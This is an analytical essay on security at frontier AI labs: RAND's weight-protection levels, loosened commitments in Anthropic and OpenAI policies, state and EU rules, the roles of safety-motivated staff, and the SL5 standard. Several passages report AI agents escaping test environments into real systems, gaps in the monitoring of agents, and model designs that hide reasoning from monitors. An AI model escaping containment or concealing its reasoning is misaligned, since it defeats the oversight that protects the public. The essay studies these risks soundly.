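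The first came on May 14, 2025, when version 2.2 narrowed ASL-3, Anthropic's standard for protecting its weights. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and said the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to ASL-3. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have fitted the standard to the defences it could have ready.

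A shortage of counterintelligence staff could explain that change. But Anthropic recruited far more of them in 2026 and still left sophisticated insiders out of scope that August, although new staff need time to become effective. Stopping such insiders also means taking access away from researchers, which investigators can't do without support from the lab's leaders.

The second change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Anthropic now argued that some old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, mentions a RAND security level among the measures affected. Anthropic also cited RAND's judgment that the strongest protection isn't possible yet without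 the government. The policy therefore separates recommendations for the whole industry from a roadmap of Anthropic's own goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that structure.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a lab that has promised impossible security must stop work, break its promise or decide that its model isn't dangerous enough for the promise to apply. The last option is tempting and would make the lab's risk assessments less honest. But the new policy also removes a strong reason to finish security work on time. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months later, so leaders can slow down without a promise that forces them to, but they can also start again whenever they consider the progress good enough.

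OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to harden security by the time a model posed "high" risk, so that nobody could get around the safeguards by stealing the model. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a document for governments that want to work with OpenAI, the company states that its security measures "scale with the capabilities of our models". This claim is hard to check, since security can improve with every model and still be too weak.

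So both companies have made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. The fear of falling behind explains this well. A shortage of specialists wouldn't, because a rival's weak safeguards don't make it harder to hire anyone.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or copying, by insiders as well as outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a lab could lose its weights to a foreign government and have no duty under that rule to tell California.

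A law that holds companies to their own commitments may also encourage them to promise less. Anthropic wrote a document for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as a sign that labs will write one document for the law and another "for real".

The European Union's AI Act goes further in principle. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk (risk on a very large scale) to adequately protect those models and the machines and buildings that house them. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights,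 within five days of learning of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Neither set of rules requires a lab to reach SL4 or SL5. Amodei's proposals would come closer. He wants companies to assess security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and he wants regulators to be able to block the work if the risk is unacceptable. This would address the labs' reluctance, because a lab that isolates its systems on its own loses ground to its rivals. If every American lab had to do it, their relative positions would change much less. Chinese labs wouldn't have to follow these rules, so American labs would still lose some of their lead over them.

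But outside checks can conflict with security. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to have the kind of access employees have, and each evaluator is one more person who could leak information. Mowshowitz notes that the labs haven't fully delivered the access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

### What one lab can't hire

Even a lab with plenty of staff and willing leaders couldn't reach SL5 soon, because it would have to wait for new chips and probably for the government's help. It can't reach SL5 until the slowest part is finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suitable chips take 36 months to develop, a vetting system run with the government takes 24, and isolating the lab's own systems takes 18. If the lab doubles its security team and isolates its systems in nine months instead of 18, it still has to wait 36 months for the chips.

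Part of what labs lack is information, such as the classified threat assessments that Rosen wants the government to share. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic has said that protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security and requires government and industry to cooperate. The government gained another reason to get involved in December 2026, when the NSA warned that AI companies' undisclosed discoveries posed a significant threat to encryption. An adversary who stole those discoveries might be able to read a great deal of secret Western data.

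But the labs apparently haven't even finished SL3, although RAND's plan for it takes a year at most. If technology and government help were the main constraints today, the labs would already have done all the work that needs neither. Immature chips may explain why nobody has reached SL5, but not why a lab would still be below SL3. Companies with unfinished security work of their own also have an incentive to talk about what the government should do.

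Labs' lack of willingness best explains the gap up to SL3, because the measures are known and Anthropic found people quickly once it made security a priority. A lack of specialist skills probably matters more at SL4. At SL5, labs need willingness, specialist skills, chips and government help all at once, and the chips and government help will probably take the longest.

### Can specialists make security cheaper?

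A lack of people and a lack of willingness may not be rival explanations, because leaders are more willing to adopt a precaution that disrupts work less, and a good specialist can reduce the disruption. Suppose the obvious way to isolate a lab's research would slow it by 20 percent, but its leaders will accept a slowdown of only 5 percent. Ordinary staff can recommend only the obvious design, and the leaders will refuse it. A specialist who finds a design that slows research by 4 percent can get nearly the same protection without changing anyone's values.

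Some of the labs' recent work follows this pattern. Anthropic began with restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, rather than locking down all of its research at once. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which removes some of the ways an attacker could get in through a supplier. A few years ago a lab might have rejected this as far too much work, but Claude is now speeding up the programming. People still have to decide which software to replace first and check that the new version is safer, because code that a model writes quickly can contain new flaws.

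The objection is stronger for weights than for algorithmic secrets. Most researchers can do their jobs without ever copying the weights, so a clever design can keep the files out of researchers' reach and hardly disturb their work. But researchers can't use each other's discoveries without hearing about them, so however well a lab designs its system, its leaders will have to accept some loss of speed to protect secrets.

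Leaders also influence where specialists choose to work. A lab that takes security seriously should find it easier to recruit, because an expert with several offers has little reason to choose a lab that will ignore their advice. Similarly, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear. If this works for security, specialists can put pressure on labs they never join, but only because they are hard to replace.

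## What have safety-motivated people changed?

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser could only guess what a security specialist who worried about catastrophe would do differently. There are now several years of cases to check such guesses against. Someone with that worry might:

- defend against threats that colleagues leave out
- take or stay in jobs that equally skilled people would refuse
- keep pressing managers who don't want to listen
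- work on problems that no company will pay anyone to solve

It's much easier to find out what safety-motivated people did than what difference it made, because we can't observe what would have happened with someone else in the job. Several of the best-known cases also involve researchers, who weren't responsible for security.

### Defending against different threats

When Nova DasSarma worked on security at Anthropic in 2022, part of her job was the usual work of protecting expensive intellectual property from hackers. But she and her colleagues were also trying to work out how to test a very capable model without letting it escape or letting criminals get in. 80,000 Hours concluded from its interview with her that even the best methods were nowhere near good enough. ChatGPT hadn't come out yet, and a conventional security engineer would have had little commercial reason to worry about a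 model escaping.

Jeffrey Ladish, who also worked on Anthropic's security that year, argued publicly that AI researchers should learn to think like attackers. One of his examples was a researcher who isn't sure what a code-writing model can do, puts it in a standard software container and considers the problem solved. Four years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, so Ladish and DasSarma were right to worry about this.

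Despite the early work on containment, Claude models also reached real systems from test environments in the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. People outside the company can't tell whether that work prevented many more cases or had little influence on how Anthropic ran its tests in 2026.

Worry about catastrophe also influenced the choice of threat in the draft standard for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues intend it mainly for a lab that has almost automated AI research. They expect such a lab's models to be worth more for internal research than for anything the lab sells. A conventional security team told to protect revenue might well start with the products.

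Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the draft, gave some of the reasoning in a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*. She argued that American labs would still need security if China caught up and had nothing left to steal, because two evenly matched rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other. If AI research were speeding up rapidly, a lab that lost a few weeks to sabotage might never recover its position. Sabotage could also do gradual damage that would be very hard to notice, such as making a model perform slightly worse than it should.

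Concern about AI catastrophe seems to have given safety-motivated people a head start of several years on threats from AI itself. That head start ended after the Hugging Face incident, because any competent security chief then knew that an AI agent could be an intruder, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Taking harder jobs, and leaving them

Economists generally expect people who share their employer's mission to accept lower pay and need less supervision. Much of the research on this concerns charities and public services, where workers often give up a better salary elsewhere. It is a poor guide to frontier labs, where a senior investigator can earn half a million dollars a year before stock. Because a security engineer who is very worried about AI can also be very well paid at a lab, taking the job reveals little about motive. Government and non-profit jobs pay less, so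 they would be a better test, but nobody has compared how long safety-motivated and conventional security staff stay in them.

Some safety-motivated people have made sacrifices, but mostly when leaving their companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign an agreement limiting what he could say. He had belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power to the team's area of research. According to Aschenbrenner, the company used that promise to recruit people and then didn't keep it. Both heads of the team left in May 2024, and the team dissolved.

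Anthropic has lost people in a similar way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in 2026 with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). Ladish also left and went on to run Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

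Of these people, only Ladish had worked in security. Still, their departures suggest that caring about safety can make people either more or less likely to stay. If a lab breaks a promise about safety, an engineer who joined because of that promise has more reason to leave than one who joined for the salary. A lab that wants to benefit from safety-motivated staff therefore has to keep acting in ways they approve of, while conventional staff demand much less.

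### A memo to OpenAI's board

Aschenbrenner made the best-documented attempt to press a lab's leaders about security. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. By his account, he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful.

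A few weeks later, he says, there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pestered the company's leaders about security. Within days he could tell that the leaders were very unhappy, and HR gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He says that someone from HR also told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

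OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that it had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because he had already received a warning over the memo.

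OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the 2023 hack of OpenAI's staff forum. Both accounts may be partly right, since OpenAI could sincerely believe that it fired him for the leak even if his earlier warning had made it less forgiving. He had also caused friction by refusing to sign the staff letter supporting Sam Altman during the boardroom crisis of November 2023, and he admits that he wasn't always diplomatic.

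It isn't clear which incident prompted him to go to the board. The New York Times connected the memo to the hack of the staff forum. But according to CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with that incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If she is right, an incident a few weeks after his memo must have been a different one. According to a correction to the podcast's transcript, a link originally attached to his remark led to the wrong incident. So OpenAI may have had another serious breach in 2023 that it has never described publicly, or somebody may have the order of events wrong.

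#### Did the memo improve security?

The memo's only direct effect on record is the board's pestering, which Aschenbrenner himself reported. OpenAI's security improved afterwards. The company put a former NSA director on its board in June 2024 and hired Dane Stuckey as its security chief that October, and OODA Loop dates the company's tougher approach to the same year. These changes are roughly what one would expect if the memo had worked.

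We would also expect these improvements without the memo. OpenAI was becoming much more valuable, and the largest burst of activity came after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. According to City AM, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wasn't responding to any specific breach. Matt Knight, its head of security in 2024, said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. A company would say both things in any case. At most, we can say that the memo may have led OpenAI to make some improvements sooner.

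Bringing them forward by a year might not have mattered much in 2023. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times in June 2024 that it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if somebody else owned her company's latest model. But a lab needs years to build strong defences, so Aschenbrenner could have been right to complain before the models were dangerous.

Aschenbrenner's memo was unusual because he went over his managers' heads about something that wasn't his job. Its concerns were more common. Plenty of conventional security chiefs ask for more money, as Stamos did at Yahoo, and people who weren't worried about AI also feared foreign spies. Going over his managers' heads took strong feelings of some kind, and his were partly about safety and partly about American national security.

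Persistence can also be counterproductive if it gets an engineer fired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt engineer wins 10 percent of arguments about security but has a 20 percent chance of losing the job after each one. A tactful engineer wins only 6 percent but has a 1 percent chance of dismissal. If each has up to 20 arguments to make, the blunt engineer will make about 5 on average and win 0.5, while the tactful engineer will make about 18 and win 1. In this example, caring a lot helps only if the engineer is also patient enough to stay employed.

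On the other hand, a dismissed employee can speak more freely. Two months after losing his job, Aschenbrenner published a long essay about the future of AI that went viral and later served as the investment thesis for his hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). In the essay, he urged labs to lock down their secrets, and he reached far more people than he could have with an internal memo. He might have influenced lab security more from outside OpenAI than from inside, though there is no good way to measure either.

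### When concern for safety conflicts with secrecy

Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to keep its secrets better. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, ran into trouble with the rules that protect those secrets. None of them was on the security staff.

The dispute was about how models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni says he got permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and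 removed company secrets before sharing it.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their messages with him. Some of the messages were gone because the researchers had set the Signal app to delete them automatically. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

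According to Financial Express, OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It repeated that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. It said using Signal, which it hadn't approved, wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, but it didn't disclose the others.

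The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. According to the Associated Press, Korbak had been on the team working with METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and he wrote on X that talking to METR was his job. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for getting into an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. After opening a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which conflicts with the reason Wang says she was given.

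If Wang's account is accurate, her part of the affair began with a failure to remove access that somebody no longer needed. Removing such access is one of a security team's most basic jobs, and doing so would have prevented the mistake.

The disappearing messages are harder to judge. Korbak called them basic good practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone. But they also prevent an employer from checking what an employee told an outsider, and prevent an innocent employee from proving that they leaked nothing. An insider-risk investigator tracing a real leak would worry about missing messages whatever the researchers' intentions were.

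The conflict would remain even if everybody behaved well. A model's design is an algorithmic secret, and a rival could save months by learning it. But outsiders need to know something about the design to judge whether people can still monitor the model, so the same few sentences that warn the public can also help a competitor. Anthropic also faces this conflict. In October 2026, it offered METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share some kinds of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks.

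Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If many of them are, OpenAI may have made its secrets a little safer while losing some of the warnings that would help it notice a dangerous model. A lab can reduce this problem by writing down what employees may tell evaluators and through which channels, as Korbak has asked. Clear rules would also help investigators tell a leak from an authorised conversation.

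OpenAI has continued to give outside evaluators access. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, OpenAI agreed to have six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo is allowed to explain publicly what limits OpenAI put on its work. The three researchers had called for this kind of arrangement, but they may not have caused it, because OpenAI said when it fired them that it was already finalising such contracts.

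The case suggests a drawback to hiring safety-motivated security staff. An investigator who suspected one of them would struggle to tell whether a private conversation with a safety organisation was part of the job.

### Working on problems with no market

A security standard is useful to every lab, but a lab that develops one pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Similarly, hardly any ordinary customers ask for defences against the most capable states. Markets tend to produce too little of both, so these are natural areas for people who care more about security than profit to make a difference.

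#### How RAND's levels reached the labs

RAND's 2024 report on model weights is probably the biggest success of this kind. RAND is a non-profit, and Nevo, who directed the centre that produced the report, was mainly worried about the misuse of stolen models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised a fuller list of security measures once RAND had published. Chaver writes that the report has become a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

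The levels gave companies, governments and critics a common way to talk about security. Before 2024, if a lab said its security was strong, outsiders had no agreed way to question the claim. When the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that two labs were at or just below SL3, readers could look up which attackers that level should stop.

Getting an idea into a lab's policy is much easier than changing its defences, however. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities. But Google may also accept the risk if it judges the security adequate for another reason, such as that it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every lab fell short of the recommended level, each could cite the others to justify its own security. Google may also accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits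 of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

The RAND report also made it easier for Anthropic to stop promising SL5. When Anthropic loosened its security commitments in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 wasn't yet possible.

RAND's security levels may not have improved security at the labs very much. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. The ratings reported for OpenAI and Anthropic 19 months later were about the same as her guess for a typical lab. These are rough judgments by different people, and a lab has to improve its security fairly quickly just to stay at the same level while attackers get better AI tools. Still,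 the judgments give little support to the claim that the scale has transformed security.

RAND's August 2026 plan for SL3 may be more useful to the labs' engineers than the original report, because it gives specific requirements. Philanthropic money partly funded it, which fits the idea that no lab would have paid for it alone.

Chaver gives another example of an idea moving from a small policy organisation into a product. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to publicly promote checking where AI chips are located, which could help governments notice smuggling. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned the idea, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Nvidia might have done this on its own once the government was interested, but someone had to bring the idea to the government's attention first.

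#### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. It wants American labs to have the option of SL5 within a few years, meaning that a lab would be prepared to switch to SL5 conditions within about six months of deciding to. This is a sensible compromise with labs that fear losing speed, because they can start the slow preparations, such as chip design and construction, before they take on the disruptive restrictions.

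Thiergart spoke of about 40 participants in May 2025. By March 2026, the technical group alone had 100, and the task force had published a first draft of its standard. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security people from rival companies, including Stuckey; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief; and Vijay Bolina, a former security chief at Google DeepMind. They caution that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Getting them to contribute to the same document is still an achievement, and a lab that tried to organise it would have seemed to be writing rules for its competitors.

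The draft identifies several problems that companies had little reason to solve. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips can protect data while they process it, but the protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, which an attacker might control. Sellers of such chips also don't claim that the chips resist physical tampering. Most customers don't need that protection, but a lab that a state might attack could need it. The draft mentions a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor.

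Some of its requirements may be impractical. Nobody knows whether a lab can secure a long-distance connection between data centres against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, a lab that trains one model at several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them once a day.

The task force hasn't yet made any lab secure against a state. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it will also produce working prototypes of new defences and proposals for joint research with government agencies. Prototypes would be stronger evidence of progress than a standard, since a standard can require a chip feature that nobody has managed to build.

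Thiergart suggested that governments could create the missing market by offering cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, to data centres that reach a certain security level. A lab would then have a commercial reason to buy the protection, and conventional staff could do most of the remaining work.

### Could better security make things worse?

People who worry about catastrophe disagree about whether to help labs protect their models. Chaver, who wants more people to do this work, calls several of the arguments against it reasonable.

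Tighter security may concentrate power. At SL5, only a small group of vetted people could access a lab's best model, and few outsiders would know what it could do. That keeps out thieves, but it also makes it easier for the company's leaders, or a government that controls them, to use the model for their own purposes without anyone noticing. Leaks sometimes serve as a crude check on this. The public heard about Astra's less readable reasoning because somebody apparently broke OpenAI's rules.

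Secrecy can also make rivals more nervous. A government that knows a foreign lab is still far from a dangerous breakthrough can take its time. If it can't find out, it may assume the worst and cut corners in its own programme, or even attack the lab before the model is ready. Some spying might therefore make the world slightly safer, for the same reason that countries with nuclear weapons let each other's inspectors and satellites count their missiles. But a government can learn how far along a model is without getting a copy, so this is no reason to let spies take the weights.

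Another worry is that security work helps a lab go faster. Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards, including against theft, once a model reached a certain level of ability, so an engineer who finished those safeguards removed an obstacle to the next model. The same is true of Anthropic's current pause. The sooner its staff protect the weights and improve alignment to its satisfaction, the sooner it will start training.

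An example with invented numbers shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose a lab with poor security would wait six months before training a new model, which would then carry a 2 percent risk of catastrophe through theft and a 2 percent risk from its own misbehaviour. A good security specialist halves the risk from theft to 1 percent, so the lab starts training immediately. But safety researchers then have six months less to prepare, which raises the risk from misbehaviour to 3 percent. The total risk is about 4 percent either way, and the only difference is that the lab has its product sooner.

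The example assumes that the lab would have waited. Labs have usually kept going with security they knew was imperfect, and in that case the specialist's work has no downside. The objection is most serious at a lab that keeps its promises, because that lab is more likely to stop when its security isn't good enough.

Others doubt that security can work at all against future AI. Thiergart accepts that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but thinks that strong containment could give people time to find a better solution.

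### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Several years of unusually motivated leaders and staff appear to have given Anthropic no clear security advantage over OpenAI. Both companies were reportedly at or slightly below SL3 in December 2026. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they were worried about safety, and it employed people like DasSarma and Ladish when it was very small, so one might expect it to be ahead if motive made a large difference to security.

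The comparison is weak evidence. RAND's scale has only five levels, each covering a wide range, so one lab could be considerably better protected than the other and get the same rating. Two companies are also far too few to draw conclusions from. Even if Anthropic had been a whole level ahead, its size, its choice of cloud suppliers or a few good hires could easily have been the reason.

OpenAI is also a poor example of a lab without safety-motivated people, since it employed Aschenbrenner and the three researchers it fired in 2026. Its security chief helped with the SL5 draft, while Anthropic's came from Netflix. The two labs have competed for the same conventional experts, used similar methods and faced similar pressure to release new models, so it would be surprising if their security differed much.

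The labs do differ in what they say about their security. Anthropic has published more about its weaknesses, and it delayed a model partly to protect the weights better. Its leaders could have done both for commercial reasons or because they worry about catastrophe. If concern about safety has made Anthropic different, that is so far easier to see in its leaders' decisions than in its security rating.
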